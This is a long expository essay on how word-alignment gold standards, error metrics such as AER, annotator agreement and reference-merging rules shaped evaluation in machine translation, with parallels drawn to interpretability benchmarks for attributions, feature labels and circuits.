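# What word alignment evaluation teaches about gold standards for interpretability

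## Word alignments, model explanations and gold standards

Word alignment is the task of marking which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. For the French sentence *Le programme a été mis en application* and the English *And the program has been implemented*, most people who read both languages would pair *Le* with *the*, *programme* with *program*, *a* with *has* and *été* with *been*. *Implemented* corresponds to three French words, *mis en application*, and *And* has no counterpart. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used this pair to introduce word alignment in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). They also gave a harder example, *Les pauvres sont démunis* and *The poor don't have any money*. Here *sont démunis* matches *don't have any money* only as a whole, so they linked each of the two French words to each of the four English ones.

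Every such pair of words is a link, and an alignment is a set of links. The first example has seven links and the second has ten. From the late 1990s, machine translation researchers asked people to align sentences by hand so that they could score software against the human answers. Researchers call a set of answers used this way a gold standard, or a reference. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, now builds its own references and runs into problems that alignment researchers met first. Some questions have more than one defensible answer, annotators disagree, and a score can improve when what it is meant to measure does not.

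### Why translation systems needed alignments

The demand for alignments came from engineering. A statistical translation system, the dominant kind until neural networks displaced it in the 2010s, estimates from a large body of translated text how probable one sentence is as a translation of another. Nobody can do this by counting whole sentences, since there are far too many of them. Brown and colleagues therefore treated the alignment as a hidden variable. The probability of a French sentence F given an English sentence E is a sum over every possible alignment a:

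Pr(F | E) = Σₐ Pr(F, a | E)

Each term in the sum breaks down into smaller probabilities about words that a computer can estimate, such as the chance that *program* gives rise to *programme*. The obstacle is the number of terms, because a pair of sentences with l and m words has 2^(lm) possible sets of links. For the six English and seven French words of the first example, that is about 4.4 trillion. Practical models reduce this number by allowing each French word at most one link.

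Later systems translated phrases instead of single words, and they took the phrases from aligned text. As Li (2022) describes in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, these systems aligned the whole training corpus, collected all the phrases that each phrase mapped to, and turned the counts into a table of probabilities. In an excerpt from one such table, German *Europa* corresponds to English *Europe* with probability 0.887 and to *European* with 0.054. It also corresponds to *we* with probability 0.002, presumably because of wrong links. GIZA++, the standard alignment software well into the 2010s, learned the links from translated sentence pairs, without human alignments. It guessed links from word probabilities, re-estimated the probabilities from those links, and repeated the two steps many times.

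### Scoring an alignment against a reference

An alignment tool that learns without word links made by people still needs an outside check, which was usually a small set of sentence pairs aligned by hand. In *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, Och and Ney (2003) tested their aligners on 354 German–English sentence pairs from spoken dialogues about appointments and travel, and on 500 French–English pairs from the Canadian parliament.

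The comparison requires both precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of reference links that the aligner found. An aligner that proposes only its safest links will tend to have high precision and low recall, while one that links every source word to every target word finds all the reference links, but most of its links are wrong. Which measure matters more depends on the use. Och and Ney recommended favouring recall for statistical translation and precision for compiling dictionaries.

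Both numbers depend on each link being either right or wrong, but annotators can disagree about the links in *sont démunis*. One might mark all eight links in the phrase, and another might accept only *démunis* with *money*. Och and Ney call the notion of correspondence between words subjective. Their earlier paper, *A Comparison of Alignment Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2000), proposed a remedy, which was to let annotators mark two kinds of link. Sure links are unambiguous. Possible links cover idioms, free translations and function words, such as articles, that one language needs and the other omits. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) define sure links as those an aligner's output must contain and possible links as those it may contain. Every sure link also counts as possible.

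Two people usually annotated the same sentences, and they sometimes disagreed. A link counted as sure in the combined reference only if both had marked it sure, and as possible if either had marked it possible. A link that either annotator doubted was therefore not required, but it was still allowed.

Write A for the links an aligner proposes, S for the sure links and P for the possible links, with vertical bars for the number of links in a set. Precision then runs against the generous set and recall against the strict one:

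precision = |A∩P| / |A|

recall = |A∩S| / |S|

An aligner loses precision only for a link that no annotator would even permit, and loses recall only for missing a link that both required. Och and Ney folded the two into a single figure, the alignment error rate (AER), which runs from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst:

AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Suppose an aligner proposes 10 links for a sentence. Nine of them are possible links, and five of those nine are also sure. The reference has six sure links. Precision is 9/10, or 0.90, because one proposed link is not a possible link. Recall is 5/6, or 0.83, because the aligner missed one sure link. The error rate is 1 − (5 + 9)/(10 + 6), which is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. The four links that are possible but not sure count as correct for precision and do not affect recall.

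An older way to merge precision and recall is the F-measure, a weighted harmonic mean:

F = 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall)

The weight α (alpha) applies to precision. Precision and recall count equally at α = 0.5, and recall counts for more below 0.5. The aligner in the example scores 0.865 at α = 0.5 and 0.840 at α = 0.1 because its recall is lower than its precision. If a reference contains only sure links, AER is exactly one minus the balanced F-measure. This equality no longer holds when the reference also has possible links, and Fraser and Marcu found that an aligner could then exploit AER by proposing few links.

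All of these scores compare one set of links with another. Translation researchers wanted good links because they expected them to lead to good translations, and Och and Ney wrote that the quality of a system's output depends directly on the quality of its initial alignment. Testing that belief requires a separate score for translations. The usual one has been BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe as a measure of closeness to professional human translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates what proportion of those in the machine's output also occur in a human translation of the same text. It caps the credit for each sequence so that a system cannot gain by repeating it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the output is shorter than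 the human versions.

BLEU is also a substitute, in this case for human opinion. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English-speaking judges' ratings of Chinese–English translations, but they compared only three systems and two human translators.

### What interpretability benchmarks score

Neural translation systems have no separate alignment step, but they still use the idea. Li traces how it inspired attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on different parts of its input at different moments. For each word it produces, the network computes a number for every input word, scales these numbers to sum to one, and mixes the information from the input words in those proportions. The scaled numbers, called attention weights, resemble an alignment in which every pair of words is connected to some degree, rather than either connected or not. Some researchers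 took the weights as an explanation of how a network reached its output, but others soon disputed that interpretation.

That dispute belongs to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers choose how a neural network learns, but they do not write the procedure it ends up with. Researchers produce several kinds of explanation, and benchmarks (shared tests with fixed scoring rules) have concentrated on attributions over input words, labels for features, and circuits.

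An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. For a model that sorts film reviews into good and bad, it might produce a heat map over the sentence with most of the weight on *dull*. One family of methods estimates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the input. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, which makes a reference look attractive. Benchmark designers can ask people to highlight the words that justify the label, then compare the heat map with those highlights. If the method selects words instead of scoring them, precision and recall can measure its selection as they do alignment links.

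Labels describe features, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one concept each. Individual neurons, the network's smallest units, often make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "borzoi detector". A benchmark can then test whether the label predicts when the feature will be active, or whether several people reading the same passages would write the same label. The definition in Barez and colleagues requires a good match with the passages and also requires that changing the feature's activity changes the model's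 behaviour in a way that fits the concept.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. In a well-studied case, a small language model given the repeating sequence A B C A B can predict that C comes next. One component copies information about each item into the position after it, so the position holding C also holds information about B. At the second B, a later component finds that information and makes the model more likely to predict C.

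Researchers test such an account by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's activity and seeing what changes. If the circuit is necessary, the behaviour should fail without it, and if it is sufficient, the behaviour should survive when they replace everything outside it with activity from some other input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. A circuit is similar in form to an alignment, since it selects some of a network's connections much as an alignment selects some links from all the possible pairs of words. When a network's true circuit is known, a benchmark can compute precision and recall over connections.

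### Judgments about meaning and facts about a network

An explanation can score well because it is plausible or because it is faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction central to evaluation, crediting earlier writers with the terms. A component trained to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible text that isn't guaranteed to be faithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

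Usefulness does not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the sensible-looking maps would steer them towards the correct answers, but every map would misdescribe what the model had done.

From this they conclude that neither human ratings of explanations nor human gold labels should have any part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human labels also carry assumptions about what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Applied strictly, this rule excludes the method translation researchers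 used to build their alignment references. But the rule assumes that nobody knows how the model works, so it is much less convincing where researchers have planted the mechanism themselves.

*Ground truth*, the usual term for the correct answer behind a reference, is also ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two senses, the features of the data that determine the right label and the features that influence the model's prediction. Suppose the negative film reviews in a training set happened to mention the running time, and the model came to rely on this. The word *dull* would still make the review negative, and annotators would highlight it, but a faithful explanation would point to the running time.

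An alignment reference records a human judgment about meaning. People who read both languages are the authority on whether *démunis* corresponds to *money*, and if they disagree, it is hard to say what further fact would settle the question. An explanation is meant to describe a fact about a network, so annotators could agree perfectly and all be wrong. The distinction is not entirely clear, though. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all, since several descriptions may fit the same causal evidence and a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of the person who wrote it. The evidence from the two fields has to show how many of the problems with alignment references arose because they record human judgment, and how many would arise with any answer key.

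## How far people agree when they align the same sentences

An alignment reference records human judgment, and its makers can test that judgment by having several people align the same sentences. *Manual Annotation of Translational Equivalence* (Melamed, 1998) describes an unusually thorough test of this kind, the Blinker project at the University of Pennsylvania. Seven paid annotators linked the words of 250 pairs of Bible verses in modern French and modern English. Three annotated every pair, two annotated the first 100, and two annotated the last 150, so each pair has five annotations. The work took about 134 hours in all.

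Melamed chose the Bible because it exists in many languages and its verse numbers already show which passages correspond. He left out Ecclesiastes, Hosea and Job because scholars understand them poorly and their translations often conflict.

The annotation tool would not open the next pair of verses until the annotator had linked every word or marked it "Not Translated". Melamed had tried the task and was amazed at how many words an annotator could skip by accident. Annotators did not start from the output of alignment software, because correcting it would have biased the reference towards the software's model. Melamed acknowledged, however, that people's answers are unreliable when they are forced to make a hard decision.

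The annotators largely wrote their own rules. Melamed drafted some general guidelines, had two groups try them on ten verse pairs each, and sorted the differences into about a dozen types. Four annotators then met, discussed examples of each type and voted on how to handle it. Later problems went to everyone by email, and the majority view became the rule. Melamed's *Annotation Style Guide for the Blinker Project* (1998) contains the resulting rules. Annotators could mark words "Not Translated" only if deleting them would make the two verses more similar in meaning. If an article had no counterpart in the other verse, they linked both the article and its noun to the noun's translation. If two phrases matched only as wholes, they linked every word of one to every word of the other. For *to be an husbandman* and *cultiver la terre* (to cultivate the land), this gives 4 × 3 = 12 links.

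Melamed also offered annotators a bonus for agreeing with each other. On top of a base rate of $8.50 or $10.80 an hour, $320 would go to those whose links on difficult verses correlated best with everyone else's. In each group of five, the bottom two would get no bonus and the top one would get five times as much as the third, so one person could earn up to $200 extra. Melamed kept the description of the bonus vague so that nobody could game it.

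### Measuring agreement

To compare two annotators, Melamed used the Dice coefficient. If X and Y are their sets of links, then

D = 2|X∩Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

Suppose one annotator marks 10 links, another marks 12, and 9 of the links are the same. Then D is (2 × 9)/(10 + 12), or 0.82. This equals the balanced F-measure with either annotator's links used as the reference.

Counting every link equally would give phrases too much influence. If one annotator linked the husbandman phrases as a block and another did not, they could differ by 12 links over seven words. Melamed therefore gave each word a weight of 1 and divided it among the word's links. From the French side, each of the three words has four links worth a quarter each, so the block counts as 3. From the English side, each of the four words has three links worth a third each, so the block counts as 4. Melamed calculated D in both directions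 and took the average.

Agreement averaged 83 per cent on the first 100 verse pairs and 81 per cent on the rest, or about 82 per cent overall. When Melamed removed every link that involved a function word, the averages rose to 92 and 91 per cent. These higher figures cover much less of the text, because only 38 per cent of the English words and 34 per cent of the French words were content words, counting punctuation marks as words.

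Melamed suggested three reasons why agreement was not higher. Many paired verses differ in meaning, since the English and French Bibles were probably not translated from each other. In one verse, people bring barley and straw "to the proper place" in the English, but to wherever the king was in the French. The style guide was based on a small sample, so annotators kept meeting cases it did not cover, and Melamed lacked the time and money to keep revising it. The tool was also awkward to use when one verse was much longer than the other, because the lines between words ran together. One annotator admitted to sometimes giving up on links between distant words, which may have produced extra "Not Translated" marks.

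### Consistency and correctness

In the email about bonuses, Melamed told the annotators that the project was "more interested in consistency than correctness", because correctness was often subjective. This is reasonable if only the annotators' judgment can settle a link, but it limits what we can conclude from the 82 per cent figure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result) from validity (whether the result is correct). Annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. Melamed's figures are evidence of reliability, since people who learned these rules applied them in much the same way.

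The vote on extra articles could have gone the other way, and agreement might have been just as high. Later projects did choose different rules. *Does mBERT understand Romansh?* (2023) describes a German–Romansh reference whose first principle is to align only unambiguous words, whereas Blinker's annotators had to link almost every word. Chinese often omits a pronoun that English needs, and Li, Ge and Strassel (2009), in *Guidelines for Chinese-English Word Alignment*, link the English pronoun to the noun it refers to. Czech omits pronouns too, but one Czech–English team linked them to the verb. Two teams could each reach 95 per cent agreement among themselves and still produce references on which the same aligner scores differently.

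The annotators' level of French also had little visible connection with how well they agreed. The same pair agreed most in both parts of the data. One of them claimed the French of a linguist or professional translator, and the other claimed only enough to meet the university's language requirement. An annotator with near-native French had the second-lowest average agreement in both parts. Seven people are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if agreement depended more on following the guide than on knowing French.

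The bonuses complicate this further because they rewarded annotators for matching one another. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses the simplest scheme of this type, in which two people rate an item as high or low and earn a reward if their answers match. Suppose they should answer "high" whenever their impression of an essay is above 0.1, on a scale where impressions centre on 0. Someone whose impression is 0.11 should then answer "high", but in one version of the model there is only a 48 per cent chance that the other person's impression is above 0.1, so "low" is more likely to earn the reward. Once people just above the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, and people just above the new one have a reason to switch too. Eventually everyone answers "low" whatever their impression, and their perfect agreement carries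 no information about the essays.

Blinker's annotators were unlikely to settle on default answers just to agree with each other. They had a written guide and did not know the exact bonus formula, and a verse has so many possible links that few defaults are obvious. Melamed had no comparison group without bonuses, so nobody knows how much the money mattered. But the bonuses did give annotators a reason to leave out a good link if they thought the others would probably miss it.

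### Where two Czech–English annotators disagreed

Bojar and Prokopová studied disagreements between annotators in *Czech-English Word Alignment* (2006). Two annotators settled on simple guidelines after looking at a few sentences, then separately aligned 515 *Wall Street Journal* sentences with their Czech translations. They labelled each link as sure, possible or phrasal, using phrasal links for phrases that match only as wholes.

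The two annotators made 32,107 links in total, and 5,841 of these (18.2 per cent) had no exact match in the other annotator's work. When Bojar and Prokopová ignored link types, the mismatch fell to 9.0 per cent, so about half of it was only a difference in labels.

Nouns and verbs accounted for many of the disagreements, but the problems with nouns rarely followed a pattern. Disagreements over grammatical words were more predictable. Czech has no articles, and the annotators' links for *the* differed 40 per cent of the time. Their links for *be* differed 63 per cent of the time. They disagreed even more about pronouns. Czech usually drops a subject pronoun because the verb's form already shows the person, so *I bought* can be *Koupila jsem*, literally "bought am". The guidelines did not specify whether to link the English pronoun to the Czech verb or leave it unlinked, and disagreement reached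 80 per cent for *they* and 94 per cent for *he*.

A mismatch of 94 per cent suggests that each annotator was following a consistent habit rather than being careless. Two people who chose at random between linking and not linking would still match about half the time. The annotators differed in a similar way over commas that appeared only in the Czech, which one linked to a conjunction and the other left unlinked.

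Bojar and Prokopová also ran the aligner GIZA++ on the sentences and scored it against a reference that combined the two annotations. Czech words take many forms. Replacing them with their dictionary forms, along with a smaller adjustment for rare words, cut the alignment error rate from about 0.27 to 0.15. Almost all of the improvement was on words the annotators had agreed about. They had disagreed about roughly 15 per cent of words, and these made up about 38 per cent of the words the improved aligner still got wrong.

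The aligner failed on about 99 per cent of the words that the annotators disagreed about. The same words may be hard for people and for software, but the scoring must explain some of this overlap. If two people give conflicting answers for a word, the combined answer may be one that neither of them gave, and Bojar and Prokopová note that GIZA++ matched it only by chance. The high failure rate may therefore be due more to the reference than to the aligner.

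Human disagreement limits how well an aligner can score against human alignments. Bojar and Prokopová concluded that further progress required a slight redefinition of the task. They believed that word alignment works only up to a point and that some expressions should not have a full set of word links. They took disagreement between annotators about certain words as a sign that those words needed closer linguistic analysis. Blinker's forced choices and majority votes rest on nearly the opposite view.

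In 2016 Xu and Yvon redefined the task in *Novel elicitation and annotation schemes for sentential and sub-sentential alignments of bitexts*. They complained that sure and possible links had no clear meaning. Some annotators took a sure link to be one that holds in any context, and others took it to be the best match in the sentence at hand. Xu and Yvon asked people to judge single candidate links instead of aligning all the words in a sentence pair. A link could be sure (*dog* and *chien*), contextual (*tomorrow* and *samedi*, which means Saturday), partial (a piece of a larger match) or wrong. Agreement for English and French was still only around 0.75, even though alignment software had proposed the candidates with high confidence. Three annotators agreed 99.8 per cent of the time in a trial where they matched whole sentences, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with single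 words.

### What fuller guidelines changed

Most projects kept the task the same and improved the instructions. In 2006, *Annotation Guidelines for Czech-English Word Alignment*, by Kruijff-Korbayová, Chvátalová and Postolache, extended the Blinker guide for work on the same Czech–English collection, adding about 20 types of case and 99 examples. Annotators now linked an English subject pronoun with no Czech counterpart to the Czech verb, and usually linked an article to the Czech noun. A second annotator read the guide, practised on 20 sentences, and then agreed with the first on 93.9 per cent of links in a 50-sentence test.

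The first annotator also redid the 50 sentences after several months, and her two versions agreed at 95.0 per cent. The two annotators therefore differed by only about one percentage point more than the first annotator differed from herself. Most of their disagreement was probably slips, or cases where the same person might choose differently each time. Few projects check whether annotators agree with their own earlier work. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check.

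Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues compared their result with an 18 per cent error rate from Bojar's project and pointed to their more explicit guidelines. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the 18 per cent includes links that differed only in type, which their own figure excludes. Without link types, agreement between Bojar and Prokopová's annotators was 91.0 per cent, so the gap is about 3 points. The two figures also come from different annotators and test sets of very different sizes.

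Graça, Pardal and colleagues, in *Building a golden collection of parallel Multi-Language Word Alignments*, have better evidence, because in 2008 they measured agreement before and after revising their guidelines. Four annotators aligned European Parliament sentences in all six pairings of Portuguese, English, French and Spanish. Their agreement averaged 84.0 per cent on the first 20 test sentences. They then met and found that most of their differences came from reading the guidelines differently. For example, some had linked every compound noun as a block, while others did so only when its meaning could not be divided. They rewrote the rules, and agreement rose to 91.6 per cent on the next 20 sentences, even though these were longer and harder. Cases in which one person marked a sure link and the other marked nothing fell from 7.4 to 2.6 per cent. Clearer rules very likely helped, but two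 of the annotators had been beginners, so practice and the discussion itself may account for part of the rise.

### Freer translation

Both Czech–English projects used a collection whose Czech translators were told to stay close to the English. Interpreters cannot do this, because they translate a speech while listening to it and have to condense, reword or omit parts. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) collected about seven hours of student interpreting for *MockConf* and hired five professional translators to align it. The translators divided each speech and its interpretation into matching stretches, labelled each one (as a translation, a summary or an addition, for instance), and then linked words within the stretches. Only 43 per cent of the words in the original speeches were in stretches labelled as direct translation.

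Two of the translators annotated the same Czech–English recording. Depending on whose work served as the reference, between 24 and 30 per cent of the matched stretches were identical, or between 15 and 20 per cent if the labels also had to agree. For word links, the F-measure was 0.66 or 0.71 and the alignment error rate was 0.36 or 0.28. One translator preferred longer stretches than the other. The translators could not link words across different stretches, so disagreements about boundaries led to disagreements about links.

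An automatic aligner scored 0.65 and 0.71 on the F-measure against the same two translators. On this one recording, which is a small sample, it agreed with each translator about as well as they agreed with each other, so comparing it with either one's links could not show whether it was worse than a professional. Javorský and colleagues attribute most of the variation to real ambiguity about where translation ends and paraphrase begins. They would have liked the annotators to discuss their differences, but found this too slow to be practical.

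### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Agreement in these projects runs from about 66 to 94 per cent, but the figures do not measure the same thing.

| Project | Text | What counts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed | Bible, French–English | weighted links, all words | about 82% |
| Melamed | Bible, French–English | weighted links, content words only | about 92% |
| Bojar and Prokopová | news, Czech–English | unweighted links, type must match | 81.8% |
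| Bojar and Prokopová | news, Czech–English | unweighted links, type ignored | 91.0% |
| Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues | news, Czech–English | unweighted links, type ignored | 93.9% |
| Graça and colleagues | parliament, six language pairs | unweighted links, type ignored | 91.6% |
| Javorský and colleagues | interpreting, Czech–English | F-measure, one person as reference | 66% or 71% |

Bojar and Prokopová published mismatch rates, and subtracting these from 100 per cent gives the unweighted Dice coefficient. Their two figures are almost the same as Melamed's, but the increase from one to the other has a different cause. Melamed's agreement rose by about ten points when function words were removed, and theirs rose by nine when they ignored link types.

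The same annotations can produce different agreement figures, depending on the formula. Graça and colleagues give an example in which two people mark three links each and have two in common. The Dice coefficient is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Another common measure divides the shared links by all the different links that either person marked, which gives 2/4, or 50 per cent. By that measure, Bojar and Prokopová's 81.8 per cent would be 69.2 per cent.

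Kappa, a third option, adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues reported values of about 0.94 between their annotators. But kappa also counts pairs of words that both annotators left unlinked as agreement, and most of those are easy, such as the first word of one sentence and the last word of the other. To see how much these easy pairs raised the figure, they calculated kappa between each annotator and GIZA++ and got only 0.57. Easy pairs alone therefore could not have produced the 0.94 between annotators. A fair comparison between two sets of guidelines would need the same sentences, the same formula and annotators with similar training, and none of these projects provides such a comparison.

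### Three causes of disagreement

Melamed attributes disagreements in Blinker to gaps in the rules, careless slips and cases with no single answer, and these causes reappear in the later projects. Research on other kinds of annotation has identified similar causes. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which covers judging whether one sentence follows from another, names unclear guidelines, differences between annotators and ambiguity in the text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also separates systematic variation from random variation. The cause matters because the wrong remedy can do harm. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

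A gap in the rules tends to produce the same disagreement repeatedly, as with *he* in the Czech sentences. The remedy is to choose a rule and write it down. The rule can be fairly arbitrary, as long as people who use the reference know what it is. Bonuses or extra annotators would not have closed this gap, although a majority vote might have hidden it.

Slips are more scattered, and the people who make them will usually correct them on a second look. Having five annotations of each verse makes slips easier to spot, because one person's missed link stands out against the other four. Annotators can also be asked to check their work. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had them give a reason for each label and later judge their own reasons and one another's. One item had four reasons for one label and a single reason for another. The annotator who gave the single reason rejected it in the second round, so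 that label counted as an error. A longer rulebook does little to prevent slips, since the annotator already knew the rule, but a less frustrating tool than Blinker's might prevent some.

That leaves cases like the verse about barley and straw, where the two texts do not mean the same thing. Another rule would only make annotators agree on a convention. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting people mark an item as impossible to annotate, and Li and colleagues allowed annotators to reject unsuitable sentences. But if a project rejects too many, its reference will contain mostly easy sentences and aligners will look better than they are. A project can instead keep more than one answer. A Czech–English collection that Mareček released with a 2008 thesis includes each annotator's files as well as a merged version, so users can still see where people disagreed.

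## How the reference and the formula decide which aligner scores best

Most projects merge their annotators' work into a single reference before scoring aligners against it. This requires a rule for links that one annotator marked and another doubted or left out. Such links are usually common, and different rules can give the same aligner very different scores.

### Merging two annotators

The rule that Och and Ney proposed in 2000 is a forgiving one, since it requires only the links that both annotators were sure of. If S₁ and P₁ are one annotator's sure and possible links, and S₂ and P₂ are the other's, then

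S = S₁ ∩ S₂ and P = P₁ ∪ P₂

Before the merge, Och and Ney (2003) showed the annotators where their alignments conflicted and asked them to make improvements where they could. This should have removed many slips and left mostly real differences of opinion.

Both papers note that each annotator's own sure links have an error rate of zero against the merged reference. The merging rule guarantees this. Every link in S is also in S₁, so the first annotator misses no sure link, and every link in S₁ is also in P, so none of that annotator's links counts as wrong. Two people could agree on one link, disagree on all the others, and still both get a perfect score.

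Holmqvist and Ahrenberg (2011) separately aligned 192 sentence pairs from the European Parliament for *A Gold Standard for English–Swedish Word Alignment*. They merged their alignments by keeping every link either had made and marking a link as possible if they disagreed about it. For links between words, this gives the same result as Och and Ney's rule. Each scored zero error against the merged reference, although they had agreed on only 85.8 per cent of their labelled links. When they scored their alignments against each other, the error rates were 3.3 and 5.8 per cent, depending on whose alignment served as the reference.

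Bojar and Prokopová used a stricter rule for their Czech–English sentences. They counted a link as sure if one annotator marked it sure and the other marked it with any type of link, and they counted every other link as possible. They wanted more sure links because an aligner loses nothing by leaving out a possible one. A reference with too many possible links is therefore a weak test.

Some projects ask another person to settle disagreements between annotators. *An Evaluation Exercise for Word Alignment* (Mihalcea and Pedersen, 2003) reports on a contest in which seven teams aligned Romanian–English sentences and five of them also aligned English–French ones. The contest used Och and Ney's reference for English–French. For Romanian–English, a third annotator judged the cases where the first two disagreed, and every link in the final reference counted as sure.

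The TALP Research Center in Barcelona used something closer to a vote. Three annotators aligned 500 English–Spanish sentence pairs, compared their work to find inadvertent mistakes, and treated the remaining differences as valid alternatives. Their marks for each link were then added up, with sure counting as 1, possible as 0 and missing as −1. Two sure marks and one possible mark total 2, which is more than half the number of annotators, so the merged link is sure. Under Och and Ney's rule, the one possible mark would have made the merged link only possible. If one annotator marked a link as possible and the other two left it out, the total is −2 and the link is dropped, whereas Och and Ney's rule would have kept it.

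A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one annotator marks links a, b and c as sure and d and e as possible, while another marks a and f as sure and b and d as possible. Och and Ney's rule produces a single sure link, a, and permits all six. Bojar and Prokopová's rule makes b sure as well, because one annotator was sure of it and the other thought it possible. If an arbitrator accepts a, b, d and f, those four links are sure and the reference does not permit c or e. Four different outputs then have these error rates:

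| Links proposed | Och and Ney's rule | Bojar and Prokopová's rule | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| a, b, c (one annotator's sure links) | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| a, f (the other annotator's sure links) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| a, b, c, d, e, f | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

All four outputs score perfectly under Och and Ney's rule, even though one has a single link and another has six. The output a, b, c scores better than a, f under Bojar and Prokopová's rule but worse after arbitration, although neither the outputs nor the annotators' opinions have changed.

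### What possible links let through

Many later arguments about scoring concern Och and Ney's French–English reference, which uses sentences from the Hansards, the record of the Canadian parliament. Fraser and Marcu report that it has 19,222 possible links in 484 sentence pairs, of which only 4,376, or 23 per cent, are sure. Many of the others belong to blocks, where an annotator linked every word of one phrase to every word of another. Combining two annotators' blocks can produce even larger ones.

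*Alignment of Parallel Corpora Exploiting Asymmetrically Aligned Phrases* (Lambert and Castell, 2004) examines one of these sentences. The French is *nous souhaitons parvenir à une décision cette semaine*, literally "we wish to reach a decision this week", and the English is *it is our hope to make a decision this week*. The five sure links join *une* and *a*, *décision* and *decision*, *cette* and *this*, *semaine* and *week*, and the two full stops. The reference also permits a link from any word in *nous souhaitons* to any word in *it is our hope to*, and from any word in *parvenir à une décision* to any word in *to make a decision*. These two blocks contain 26 of the 29 permitted links.

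Lambert and Castell drew two alignments that both include the five sure links. One sensibly links *parvenir* to *make*, and both *nous* and *souhaitons* to *is our hope*. The other links *parvenir* to *a*, *à* to *decision*, *souhaitons* to *our* and *nous* to *to*. Both have an error rate of zero, as would an alignment with only the five sure links.

An annotator draws a block to show that two phrases match as wholes. But the formula scores each link separately, so an aligner gets credit for any part of the block, even one that makes no sense by itself. Lambert and Castell recommend including ambiguous links only if all the combinations they allow are equally correct. That condition is hard to meet for idioms, because annotators use blocks when the individual words do not match.

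Goutte, Yamada and Gaussier (2004), in *Aligning words using matrix factorisation*, designed an aligner that leaves no word out. It had an error rate of 11.8 per cent on the contest's 447 English–French test sentences. A much simpler method, which ran a standard aligner in both directions and kept only the links found both times, had an error rate of 5.7 per cent. This matched the best entry in the contest, although Goutte and colleagues described the method's alignments as very incomplete.

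They pointed out that a system could get a perfect score by proposing exactly the sure links, even though fewer than half the words in the test set have one. (They also say that such a system would align only about 23 per cent of words, but this figure is almost certainly the sure links' share of all links.) They considered editing the reference so that it covered every word properly, which would take a lot of time. They also considered having their aligner label its own links as sure or possible, as the reference does. They expected this labelling to improve the scores but doubted that it would make the alignments more useful.

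### Union or intersection

GIZA++ can give each word in one of the two languages only one link. When that language is German, it cannot link the compound *Zahnarzttermin* to both words of *dentist's appointment*. Researchers usually run it in both directions and combine the results. The union keeps every link found in either direction, which gives high recall, and the intersection keeps only the links found in both, which gives high precision.

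Since both alignments come from the same two runs, comparing them is a good way to see what a score rewards. These are their alignment error rates in several experiments, with the lower figure in each row being the better one:

| Experiment | Text and conditions | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Castell | Spanish–English dialogues, sure links only | 27.6% | 18.6% |
| Lambert and Castell | Hansards, mostly possible links | 9.1% | 11.4% |
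| Och and Ney | Hansards, 1.47 million training sentences | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Och and Ney | German–English dialogues, 500 training sentences | 13.6% | 16.9% |
| Och and Ney | German–English dialogues, 34,000 training sentences | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Bojar and Prokopová | Czech–English news, words as written | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Bojar and Prokopová | Czech–English news, dictionary forms | 15.0% | 17.2% |

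Lambert and Castell attributed the difference between their two results to the references. The Spanish–English reference contains only sure links, so an aligner has to find all of them. The union found 74 per cent and the intersection 58 per cent. The Hansards reference requires few links, so the intersection lost little by proposing fewer, and 98 per cent of those it proposed were permitted.

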